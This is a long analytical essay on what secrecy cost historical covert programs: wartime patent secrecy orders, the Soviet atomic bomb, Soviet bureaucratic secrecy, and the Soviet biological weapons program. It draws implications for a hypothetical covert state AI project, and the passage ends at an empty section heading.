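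Gross thinks many firms cut back on research itself, rather than continuing to invent without applying for patents, because the effect was largest among small firms, and large firms are usually the ones that switch to trade secrets. But his method may exaggerate the effect on small firms. Every owner in the sample had at least one sealed application, so those with all their applications sealed often had only one or two, and occasional inventors were more likely to stop patenting anyway. Firms with many sealed applications had also probably been serving military needs that shrank in 1945. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is less certain.

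Secrecy also kept products off the market, at least at the chemical company Du Pont. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles and looked for them in five of the company's product catalogs. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The delay seems to have ended within a few years of the secrecy orders.

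### Lost follow-on inventions

The best evidence that secrecy harmed other inventors comes from citations in later patents, which mark closely related inventions. Among patents whose owners had no government research contracts, sealed patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than comparable patents that officials had reviewed but left open. For patents filed in 1945, which spent little time under seal, the difference was 12.9 points more favorable to sealed patents. This is a large shift, given that 86% of all patents in this group were cited at least once.

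The difference was concentrated among inventions that came three or four years after the original and faded later. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Other inventors eventually returned to the sealed technology, but they had lost the years when they would otherwise have built on it.

Gross found no detectable effect on citations for contractors. They could ask permission to share a sealed invention with military suppliers and other trusted people, so some of those best placed to use it may have already known about it. Allowing this is an easy way to reduce the harm from secrecy, but each additional person who knows about an invention could leak it.

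The orders also appear to have kept technology out of public view. Gross tracked how often new words from the titles of secret patents appeared in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945 these words were no more common than new words from open patents, and then their use jumped. Wartime censorship and military classification ended or loosened around the same time, so the pattern can't be attributed to patent secrecy alone. Published text also can't show what foreign spies learned.

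The damage to the economy as a whole is unclear. The technology areas with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war. They might have grown faster without the orders, but Gross had no clean comparison group to test this.

### Losing others' knowledge and withholding one's own

A covert program has to withhold its own results, but it may still have access to everyone else's. Suppose a secret project employs 5% of the researchers in a field. If it stops publishing but keeps reading, outsiders lose access to the work of those researchers, while the project can still use the whole field's work. If it is also isolated, it loses access to the work of the other 95%. The boycott study mostly measures the loss from isolation, which could be far larger for the project.

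The patent study mainly measures what outsiders lost when they could not see an invention, since the owner still had it. Gross found that secrecy reduced citations by others, but he found no effect on owners' citations to their own earlier patents. The estimate for owners is imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the pattern is what one would expect if the main problem was that other people did not know about the invention.

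Secrecy harmed the firms that owned the inventions, which patented less afterward, but this effect applies poorly to a covert state project. A private firm loses its reason to invent if it cannot sell the result. A government that wants a weapon needs neither a patent nor a commercial market, so its position is more like that of the contractors, whose later patenting showed no clear decline.

Withholding results can still hurt a program indirectly, because outsiders who never see them can't make improvements that the program could learn from. The missing follow-on inventions in Gross's data are partly a loss of this kind, since some of the original owners would have used them. A small program in a large field would lose little this way, because most of the ideas it reads don't build on its own work. A program far ahead of everyone else would lose more. Neither study measures the effect of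 compartmentalization inside a program.

The boycott cut scientists off from journals and conferences at the same time, and Iaria and colleagues cannot fully separate the two effects. A covert program can subscribe to every journal, but sending its best people abroad to ask revealing questions may be too risky. It could therefore keep access to most written knowledge and still lose tacit knowledge.

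A covert program's access to outside knowledge also depends on what other people publish or leak, so it can end up isolated whatever it does, as many hidden nuclear programs were. A covert AI project would be in the same position if open research stopped and the leading developers' methods did not leak.

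## The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb in great secrecy while stealing information from the American project. It tested the bomb on August 29, 1949. This was 49 months after the first American test and earlier than most American officials expected. World War II had wrecked much of the country, and the scientists worked under a police chief who could send them to prison camps, but a few of them had a detailed description of the American bomb.

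The program was closer to classified than to covert. No agreement banned it, no inspectors were looking for it, and American officials assumed the Soviets would try to build a bomb. But Stalin feared an American attack and hid the program's sites and progress much more thoroughly than Groves hid Hanford.

### From small laboratory to crash program

American secrecy helped alert the Soviet Union to the American bomb project. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) tells this story from Russian publications that appeared after the Soviet collapse. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the research had become military, and wrote to Stalin in 1942. A Soviet intelligence officer had noticed the same gap and asked agents abroad to find the laboratories. By then an agent in London had already reported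 British plans for a bomb, but Stalin suspected a trick to draw Soviet resources away from the war.

The government nevertheless founded an atomic laboratory in Moscow in early 1943 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. In April 1944 it had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists.

The bombing of Hiroshima changed Stalin's priorities, and on August 20, 1945, he issued a decree setting up a Special Committee to run the project under Lavrenty Beria, who had headed the secret police since 1938. The decree also created an agency to manage the laboratories and plants, and barred other departments from interfering in its work or asking about it without special permission. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov was told he could have anything he asked for.

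Officials wrote the most sensitive words into the decree by hand, apparently because they did not trust their typists. Later decrees called the bomb a "rocket engine." In 1946 the government chose Sarov, a small town about 400 kilometers from Moscow, for the laboratory that would design it. The government then removed Sarov from maps and closed it to visitors, The Independent reported. The town had a disused monastery and a small munitions factory, but the project had to build nearly everything else. The remote location added some delay and expense, but Los Alamos had begun in much the same way.

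Other closed cities housed the production plants. In 1947 and 1948, about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building the plutonium complex in the Urals. Prisoners also mined uranium, and the historian David Holloway writes that very few of them were ever set free. The police had long run prison laboratories, where convicted engineers designed weapons, but free scientists did most of the research on the bomb. The police also supervised institutes for German specialists, including two at former health resorts near the Black Sea. The Germans worked mainly on uranium, and the Soviets kept them away from bomb design.

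### A few readers

Stolen documents reached the scientists through very few people. In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote to his superiors about plutonium by hand and made only one copy. By July he had analyzed 237 intelligence reports on the American project. In 1945 the Special Committee set up its own bureau, run by a senior spymaster, to translate and process foreign material. The most valuable item was the description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), only Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received it.

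Kurchatov therefore often knew the American answer before his staff had worked on the question. He could assign a measurement or calculation without telling them that a stolen report already contained the result. If their result matched the report, he had reason to trust both; if not, either his staff had made a mistake or the report was wrong.

These checks were important because the FBI might have planted false documents, and the project's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the atomic spies, cites these risks to explain why it helped so much that two spies had supplied the bomb design. Another spy, Oscar Seborer, may have provided further confirmation. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that he also passed on information about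 the design.

Restricting the documents made them less useful. A chemist who did not know that the reports existed could not ask whether one of them covered his problem. A few physicists could not judge everything in the reports, so Kurchatov had to give more people access, including metallurgists, chemists and the heads of other branches of the project.

The Soviets could use published information much more freely than stolen blueprints, which contained far more detail but which hardly anyone had access to. In August 1945, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that left out many technical details. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the essay quotes, describes it as a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the Soviet project. The report also led the Soviets to choose the porous-barrier method as their main way to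 enrich uranium.

### How much time the spies saved

Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the spies saved two or three years. He reasons that the country already had strong physicists and radiochemists, competent engineers and advanced prewar research on chain reactions. These strengths also helped its scientists make good use of what the spies sent. An article from the Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates."

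Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the spies saved any time, because the Soviets checked and rechecked so much of what they received, though he thinks the material greatly reduced their uncertainty. The essay argues in response that checking a design should be easier than inventing one, which is usually true. It also notes that Holloway's figure looks like an informed guess, not the output of a model.

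Participants have argued more about credit than about dates. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the bomb. Khariton was not neutral, but The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reports that a senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service also credited the physicists with most of the work, and spies had no obvious motive to understate their own contribution.

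The project's schedule may help narrow the range. Workers finished the plutonium parts for the first bomb at the beginning of August 1949, and the test took place later that month, so the rest of the bomb was evidently ready, or nearly ready, by then. Knowing the design in advance could have brought the test forward only if the designers would otherwise have needed longer than the plutonium plants did.

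Information about production probably saved more time. Of the 237 reports that Kurchatov had read by July 1943, 55 dealt with the chemistry of uranium, 29 with reactors of the type he later built, and only 10 with developing a uranium bomb. Together with the Smyth Report, the stolen material also gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had, which was a big advantage for a country with little uranium to spare. The stolen material therefore seems more likely to have saved a year or two than no time at all.

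The Soviets also wasted much of the intelligence they stole. For more than two years before Hiroshima, Kurchatov had excellent information but very few people to act on it. The war was the main reason, but Stalin's suspicion of his own spies probably contributed.

### What set the pace

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin argues that the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and competing civilian needs slowed the Soviets most. Groves had secretly bought up most of the world's known uranium, and his organization controlled 97% of it. Soviet prospectors had barely begun looking for their own. In April 1945 the mines in Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys and sometimes camels carried the ore along mountain paths.

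Kurchatov needed about 45 tons of uranium for his first experimental reactor. He got it from defeated Germany, where a Soviet team had found about 100 tons of uranium compounds. By the Soviets' account, uranium captured around the end of the war saved them at least a year, so it may have helped the project about as much as espionage did. According to Shamberg's figures, mines in Eastern Europe supplied roughly three quarters of the project's new uranium in 1947 and 1948.

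The experimental reactor started on December 25, 1946. The first full-size reactor for making plutonium followed in June 1948, but it broke down repeatedly and shut down for major repairs from January to late March 1949. A lack of plutonium was holding up the bomb, so these repairs probably delayed the test.

None of the known delays clearly came from secrecy. The uranium shortage came from isolation, and the reactor broke down because the technology was new to the people running it. Secrecy may have made such problems harder to solve.

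The uranium enrichment plant is a partial exception. When its machines kept failing, the director invited German specialists to inspect it, but after a couple of days they had nothing to suggest. Beria then gave the staff three months to fix the plant and hinted that they would otherwise go to prison. He also arranged consultations with prominent chemists, and this wider group found changes that helped. The plant might have recovered sooner if its staff could have consulted those chemists freely from the start. The delay did not affect the first bomb, which used plutonium.

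Groves expected secrecy to slow the Soviets down. In October 1945 he told a House committee that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how far it "threw security to the winds." The next month he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. This expectation is hard to reconcile with his claim that compartmentalization had made his own project more efficient.

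The Soviets needed only four years to build a bomb. Gordin thinks Groves understood the industrial obstacles but failed to account for Stalin, who could put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population's needs and seize factories from Central and Eastern Europe. Groves's forecast was wrong about so much that it can't be used to judge whether secrecy hindered the Soviets a little or a lot. Secrecy did hide their progress. In September 1948, the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

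### What the documents could not teach

Khariton's team had a working bomb design, yet took slightly longer to build a bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study the sociology of technology, see this as evidence of tacit knowledge. In an article first published in 1995, they argue that a country that obtains only the documents must redevelop the skills and judgment needed to build a bomb. If they are right, copying a bomb should be nearly as hard as inventing it, and the copy may differ from the original.

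Part of the evidence offered for the role of tacit knowledge in bomb design comes from Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicist Eugene Wigner had warned his friend Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists had badly underestimated the engineering. But a hard problem can have a solution that is easy to write down, so the laboratory's growth does not show how much of its knowledge was tacit.

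MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who stressed the importance of experienced judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. Staff whose jobs were under threat also had a reason to say that nobody could replace them.

The Soviet project is better evidence. Khariton first asked for 70 people at Sarov, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. His scientists had little experience of manufacturing, and in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer to take charge of it. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work." The finished bomb was nevertheless a very close copy of the American one.

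### The British comparison

Britain seemed to have a large advantage over the Soviet Union, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, names several of them, including William Penney, who later led the British bomb project. An American law ended the collaboration in 1946. Britain started its own project in 1947 and, like the Soviet Union, set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. The Los Alamos veterans had left their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. Fuchs, who had not yet been caught, was especially helpful because he had memorized so much for the Soviets.

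Britain still needed five years to build its bomb. An early plan for both reactors and weapons called for fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the atomic program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of those staff worked on weapons. The British veterans of Los Alamos understood how the bomb worked but had not seen every part of the work there, and their knowledge of how to handle plutonium metal, for instance, was sketchy. The British also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon.

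The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the first five countries to test a bomb.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Significant contact with earlier bomb designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No |

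In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasize that the Soviet and British copies both took longer than the original. This supports a modest version of their argument, that a country with a detailed description of the bomb or a group of veterans still had to build plants, train staff and learn to make the parts.

The comparison gives less support to the idea that experienced people were decisive. If they were, Britain should have easily beaten the Soviet Union and France. MacKenzie and Spinardi can reply that 20 veterans knew only part of what thousands of people at Los Alamos had known. But British and Soviet engineers acquired the missing skills within a few years, so those skills can't have been very hard to recreate.

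The results of first tests also count against a strong version of the argument, as its proponents concede. Every later national program's first test appears to have worked. But the first two tests by Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, failed in 1953, even though its cleared staff could consult the Los Alamos documents. Livermore had deliberately tried something new. Perhaps a fairly inexperienced team can succeed if it stays close to a proven design.

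Resources could explain much of the difference between the Soviet Union and Britain. Stalin gave the bomb priority over nearly everything else, whereas other parts of the British government resisted releasing skilled staff. Britain also had less to spend on producing bomb material, and it solved its plutonium supply problems only at the last minute. If plutonium plants determined the date in both countries, the total time is a poor measure of how hard it was to learn to build the bomb itself. The starting dates are also debatable. The Soviets took more than six years if the count begins with the founding of Kurchatov's laboratory in 1943.

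Some of the repeated work had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. The British had to redo experiments because they had left the detailed numerical results at Los Alamos. The Soviets had documents containing many of the American results, but they did not trust the results and hid the documents' existence from most of their staff. The Soviets would have repeated many of the experiments even if the documents had contained everything they needed.

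## What secrecy cost the Soviet bureaucracy

The Soviet government conducted nearly all its business in secret, from weapons production to running labor camps, and kept careful records of doing so. Historians were able to read many of these records after the state collapsed. Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, has used them to estimate what secrecy cost. Most of his evidence comes from offices and camps, so it is better evidence of administrative costs than of lost scientific ideas.

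### Tracking every document

From the 1920s, every Soviet office and enterprise had a secret department, staffed by party members and supervised by the secret police. In *Accounting for Secrets* (2013), Harrison describes how these departments tracked each classified document from the time it was typed until it was archived or burned. A note on the back gave the typist's name, the number of copies and where each copy went. The sender and the recipient each recorded the document in a separate ledger. Important offices counted their secret papers every month, and at least two officials had to sign the result. When an office burned a document, its staff signed a certificate.

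The ledgers, inventories and certificates were secret too, because the Soviet system treated even the existence of a secret as secret. Staff therefore had to keep records of these records, and then track the new records as well. In 1965, the outgoing officer of one Lithuanian KGB department handed over 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of ledgers. The handover list was also secret, so future inventories had to include it.

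Harrison compares the Soviet secrecy system to a tax on officials' working time, levied whenever a document changed hands. In 1973 about 1.3 million secret items went in and out of the Lithuanian KGB's offices, or roughly 1,000 per employee. The officials who reported this figure asked their colleagues to write less, but Harrison found no sign that anyone took specific measures.

### A third of the files

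The Lithuanian KGB's archive has a digital catalogue that describes each file, which is rare for Soviet records. Harrison used keywords in the descriptions to sort 1,003 management files opened between 1954 and 1982. He found that 34% came from tracking secret documents. Ordinary police work, the next largest category, accounted for 20%.

Harrison thinks the true share may have been higher, because the KGB seems to have burned most of its ledgers. Only about two survive from a typical year before 1983, compared with 249 from 1984 and 1985 together. But the figure may also be too high, because when an office burned ordinary files, it kept the certificate of their destruction, so some tracking records survived after the files they tracked were gone.

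Harrison is careful about applying the figure to the rest of the Soviet state. Doing so would require assuming that the KGB was no more secretive than other agencies, which he considers a strong assumption. It would also require assuming that tracking took as much work per page as everything else, which he calls completely speculative in *Costing secrecy* (2015). The second assumption is probably wrong, since a ledger entry normally took minutes and a report on dissidents could take days. A third of the files may therefore represent much less than a third of the staff's time.

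For comparison, Harrison estimates that the US Departments of Defense, State and Justice spent $5.7 billion on protecting classified information in 2010, or 3.1% of their relevant personnel costs. That is about a tenth of the Lithuanian share. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* (2023) puts the Soviet burden at about ten times that of modern democracies.

The comparison is limited because the American figure is a share of total spending, which includes the pay of soldiers who rarely handle classified documents, while the Lithuanian figure is a share of office files at a secret police agency. The American data also come from two decades after the Cold War, when computers did much of the filing. Harrison calls the comparison highly preliminary. The Soviet burden was probably heavier, but the size of the difference is unknown.

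The share of paperwork devoted to tracking secrets also doesn't measure how much output was lost. If a program's staff spent 15% of their time on paperwork and a third of that on tracking secrets, the tracking would take up 5% of their working time. This would be a real loss, but a small one compared with the delays people usually attribute to secrecy.

### The law of 1947

Harrison's second source of evidence is the 1947 law that raised the penalties for careless disclosure, which he treats as a natural experiment. Two Soviet biologists, Nina Klyueva and Grigory Roskin, had shared early results on a possible cancer drug with American scientists. Stalin saw this as a betrayal and responded that June with the law. The instructions that followed ran to 47 pages and were top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" documents could not read the rules they had to obey.

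Within days, the Gulag, the agency that ran the labor camps, put the camps' locations at the top of its own list of secrets. Commandants could therefore no longer legally identify their camps to suppliers or the bank.

In *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs* (2012), Harrison traces the effects of secrecy through one file of correspondence. In Moldavia, an oil distributor refused the camps' fuel orders. The orders were secret because they contained a camp's address, and the distributor could accept secret orders only from military units. The state bank held the camps' accounts under their full names and refused payments from camps that identified themselves by mailbox number, but the camps could not legally tell the bank their full names.

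Officials responded by protecting themselves. Subordinates reported the problem to their superiors, who then shared responsibility for any rule-breaking. The superiors consulted one another and drafted decrees that nobody would sign. One plan was to rename the camps as military units. Finance officials pointed out that military units could not have overdrafts, but the camps depended on 10.6 billion rubles of bank credit. Another official added that an overdraft would make it obvious that a "military unit" was a camp. The ministry considered the plan for months more before dropping it. Meanwhile, a timber camp whose official seals had worn out spent months trying to get permission to order new ones.

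One workaround was to carry on as before. A supply office kept using the camps' full names in its dealings with the bank and asked permission to send the names by secret courier. The ministry did not issue new rules until February 1953, after most of the fear had faded.

The episode shows how secrecy can obstruct routine business, but not how much output the camps lost. Harrison has no figures for late deliveries and no unaffected camps for comparison. Officials who wanted the rules changed also had a reason to exaggerate the disruption, and he suspects that a complete breakdown was more of a threat than a reality.

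The timing suggests that bad administration was partly to blame. The complaints in the file begin in early 1949, more than a year and a half after the law but only weeks after the ministry told camps to identify themselves by mailbox number. Some of the most secret camps, which worked on special construction, including for the atomic industry, already had a method for rail shipments. Transport officials and stationmasters along the line knew the camps' mailbox numbers and could direct the goods. Evidently, informing a small group of intermediaries in advance can prevent much of the trouble.

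### Who could be trusted

Soviet officials and specialists needed KGB clearance before they could see secret documents. In Lithuania in 1971, about a quarter of the 16,000 employees at the most sensitive facilities had clearance of some kind. The checks sometimes took so long that managers appointed people without waiting for the result. When the KGB later noticed, managers stalled or negotiated to keep these appointees.

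The KGB in Lithuania refused about 7% of applications in 1973 and again in 1981. The American National Security Agency refused a similar share, 8%, in 2011, although several other American agencies refused 1.2% or less. But the Soviet rate understates how many people the system excluded, because managers had little reason to nominate anyone who would obviously fail.

The reasons for suspicion often had nothing to do with the job. Harrison examined KGB lists from 1972 of 79 people in the Lithuanian city of Panevėžys who held senior posts despite "compromising evidence" against them. Of the 128 pieces of evidence, 115 concerned the past, such as a wealthy family background or a relative's resistance to Soviet rule. Only three concerned the person's own current behavior, such as going to church or criticizing the government.

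The KGB seems to have given more weight to current behavior when it refused someone clearance. A separate list of ten people who were refused contains five reports of current behavior. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the KGB may have been somewhat more discriminating than the longer list suggests. All ten still held the jobs for which they had needed clearance, so a refusal did not always remove a useful person.

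Some economists think a dictator will test able subordinates more strictly because they would make more dangerous rivals. In *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (2014), Harrison and Zaksauskienė say that the KGB's checks may have selected against talent. They argue that the Soviet economy was designed to limit the damage by mass-producing machinery and weapons, since ordinary people with basic training could run that kind of production.

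That defense is much weaker for research, where a few exceptional people can make a large difference. The lists don't measure ability, so they can't show whether the KGB turned such people away. The harm would also depend on the grounds for refusal. A program that rejects people with large gambling debts loses some good scientists by chance, but rejecting people for speaking their minds may remove those most likely to challenge a bad idea.

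### Hiding from buyers and superiors

Soviet managers used secrecy to avoid scrutiny. In the 1930s, weapons designers used it to keep away buyers and competitors. Civilian ministries also labeled illegal bonus funds "secret" to hide them from auditors. Arms factories had to charge the military their costs plus a fixed margin, but their managers called the costs a military secret, so the buyers could not check whether they were overpaying. Press reports suggest that similar practices continued into the 1980s.

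Some ministries kept information from each other. In 1948, while preparing a budget that included the upkeep of the labor camps, the finance ministry asked the interior ministry to confirm the number of prisoners and guards. The interior ministry refused because too many finance and bank staff would see the figures. In his chapter *Secrecy*, Harrison quotes the Leningrad party chief Andrei Zhdanov complaining in 1936 that people responsible for new production lines did not know what the programs were. Zhdanov added that enemy sources learned such things before party officials did.

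The KGB also suppressed a tool that would have helped researchers. In the early 1950s, the engineer Vladimir Fridkin built a Soviet photocopier, and colleagues at his institute asked him to copy articles from foreign journals. Harrison recounts that the KGB found out and ordered the machine dismantled. The state was worried about any uncontrolled copying, and scientists lost an easy way to share published work that contained no Soviet secrets.

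Over decades, Soviet leaders lost track of their own military spending. The official defense budget for 1980 was 17.1 billion rubles, or about 3% of national output, while the CIA estimated 94 billion, or 15%. The Soviet government had begun publishing false figures around 1960 to help in arms control talks, and over time officials hid the real costs in subsidies and other budgets. When Gorbachev wanted an honest total in the late 1980s, his officials produced a figure they themselves considered implausibly low. One senior official proposed inventing a more believable number. In 1989 Gorbachev announced 77.3 billion rubles, which Western experts also doubted.

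Soviet pricing also contributed to this ignorance. Planners set prices by decree, and the official prices of weapons bore little relation to what it cost to make them. Even a completely open Soviet government would have struggled to calculate its military spending. But outside economists could have found the hidden subsidies much earlier if they had been allowed to look.

### Security and usability

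Harrison describes these costs as a trade-off between security and usability, a term he borrows from computing. A computer locked in a safe is very secure, but nobody can use it. In his model, a ruler has potential output *X* and chooses a level of secrecy *σ*. The ruler loses *s*(*σ*) to managers' unauthorized side deals, which secrecy discourages, and *t*(*σ*) to slower official business, which secrecy makes worse. The ruler is left with

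*R* = *X* − *s*(*σ*) − *t*(*σ*).

The total is largest when −*s*′(*σ*) = *t*′(*σ*), where a little more secrecy would cost as much as it saved. Near that point the total changes slowly, so slightly too much secrecy does little harm. Harrison's camp records support only the model's claim that stricter secrecy made official business more costly. He doesn't know whether Stalin went past the best level of secrecy.

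Åslund (2023), in a favorable review of *Secret Leviathan*, objects to Harrison's claim that some secrecy makes a state more capable. He points out that the Nordic countries have been extremely open since the 18th century and have some of the most effective governments in the world. This is a good objection to secrecy as a general principle of government, but it has less force for a covert program, which would lose everything if outsiders discovered it. Its leaders could rationally accept much more disruption from secrecy than an ordinary ministry should.

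### From a secretive state to a single program

A small covert program would avoid many of the burdens that secrecy placed on the Soviet bureaucracy. A decree from Moscow might change hands hundreds of times, with clerks recording every step. A few hundred people at one site have far fewer documents to pass around, and software can do most of the logging.

A covert program would probably find it harder to deal with suppliers than the camps did. The camps and their suppliers belonged to the same government, which wanted the deliveries made, and they still spent years arguing over names and addresses. A covert program may have to deceive its suppliers and sometimes its own government's regulators. It can set up a front company in advance, but any change of plan might require another false explanation.

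Clearance would also work differently on a small scale. A program that needs only 50 specialists may be able to avoid most of the delay by choosing people the state has already vetted. But if only five people in the country have a particular skill, rejecting one of them could matter more than rejecting 7% of applicants across a whole bureaucracy.

Weak oversight is the Soviet problem that would be hardest to avoid in a small program. A head of state can watch one project more closely than an entire arms industry, but probably lacks the expertise to judge its technical claims. Most of the people who could judge them either work on the project or don't know it exists. Two or three independent reviewers would help, but each would be another person who could expose the project.

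## The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest historical precedent for a great power cheating on a restraint agreement. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons. It then expanded its program and ran it in secret until about 1992. The United States, its main rival in the field, had ended its program in 1969.

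Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928. No treaty banned the research then, so the program was merely classified for more than four decades and became covert only with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention provided for no inspections, so Soviet leaders could hide the program more easily than a state cheating on a closely monitored agreement could.

The Soviet Union had decided to expand its biological weapons program before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. By the late 1960s the Soviet military had a strong nuclear arsenal and saw less need for biological weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well-connected in the Kremlin, revived the military's interest with a paper that urged the use of the latest biotechnology. According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), a secret decree launched the modern program in 1971.

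### A civilian front

In 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, which officially belonged to civilian industry. The Ministry of Defense funded it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. Many of its plants also made medicines and veterinary products, some for export, so the cover story was partly true. Biological laboratories and factories look much the same from outside whatever they make, which limited what satellite photographs could show.

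Smithson, a consultant who has visited 16 of the program's sites and interviewed more than 100 of its scientists, estimates that the program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the military and 10,000 for the agriculture ministry. This hidden workforce was perhaps half as large as the Manhattan Project's. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 civilian institutes and plants plus five military ones.

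Most recruits thought they were taking ordinary research jobs. Smithson describes four levels of clearance. Scientists at the lowest level studied some property of a microbe and heard nothing about weapons. At the second level, officials told them that their work would help defend the country against an American program. Scientists did not learn that the work was for attack until the third level. At the fourth, they learned details of particular weapons and some of the links between projects. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

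Newcomers found it odd that managers told them not to talk to people in neighboring laboratories. Many guessed the purpose of the work but did not dare to ask. Others objected to it in private but feared what would happen if they quit. The KGB guarded the sites and spied on the staff. Each participating ministry kept separate offices for the weapons work, and the justice ministry had separate judges and lawyers for the program's legal problems.

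### How outsiders found out

The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 American military intelligence had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a doctor who knew that some patients' symptoms did not fit that explanation. But the United States declined to make a formal complaint under the convention, as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes. It was not until 1994 that independent scientists led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published their finding that the weapons program had caused the outbreak, Brickley writes in *Matthew Meselson*.

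During the 1980s, American intelligence reports identified at least seven military sites and the council that supervised the program. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, said the reports never had much credibility because they too often went beyond the evidence. British and American officials tended to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. The Soviet government then agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites. Staff hid what they could and memorized cover stories, but the visitors still saw equipment and safety systems that did not fit the work their hosts described. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the breach of the Biological Weapons Convention in January 1992. Biopreparat's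 former deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected the same year and supplied much more detail.

The Soviet Union had run a huge covert program for seven years before the accident and for 17 years before a senior insider revealed it. Keeping it secret for so long was remarkable for an organization with tens of thousands of staff, and owed a lot to closed borders and a feared secret police. Only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad.

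### Knowledge that stays with a team

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, thinks the Soviet program achieved very little for its cost. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) argues that developing such weapons is slow and expensive and rarely meets expectations, however much a country spends. It estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion over about sixty years, compared with $700 million for the American program over 27 years. Nobody can price Soviet military work accurately, as Gorbachev's officials found, but the gap is fiftyfold, so the Soviet figure could be well off and the program would still have cost far more than the American one.

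She makes two comparisons to show how poor the return was. By the 1960s, the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one, despite what she calls a 20-year head start. (The Americans began in the early 1940s, so the lead was closer to 15 years.) During the two decades of illegal work after 1972, the Soviets tried to make a new generation of weapons by genetic engineering. She judges that they failed, even though they had vastly more staff and money than before.

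Her explanation begins with tacit knowledge. Biologists work with living things, which react to small differences in their surroundings and handling, so a written procedure rarely contains everything a newcomer needs. She gives a civilian example in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview. A young researcher from Belgium spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one routine step in preparing cells. He could do it by the end of his stay, but it stopped working when he got home, and his colleagues suspected that the water was the cause.

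A weapons program also needs people from many disciplines, and some of what they learn is held collectively by the team. Each member knows a part, and the work succeeds because they are used to solving problems together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge. A scientist who moves to another institute can't take it along, and it fades if the team breaks up.

Compartmentalization makes both kinds of knowledge harder to pass on. Turning research into a product takes constant discussion between the people working on the early and late stages, because fixing a late problem may require changing earlier work. The Soviet authorities avoided direct links between institutes to limit what each person knew, and her book reports that this repeatedly caused trouble when work moved from research to production. Scientists who got stuck might not know who else was in the program or who had already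 solved the problem. Good ideas at one institute often did not spread to others.

The best evidence for this part of her argument comes from exceptions to secrecy within the program. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, Nolan's (2015) review of her book, reports that Soviet success rates measurably improved when the government let scientists communicate more openly. Comparing the same program under different rules is better than comparing countries. But the government relaxed the rules when it badly wanted a particular result, and it presumably gave those projects more money and better people too, so the improvement can't be credited to open communication alone.

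### What the cover story cost

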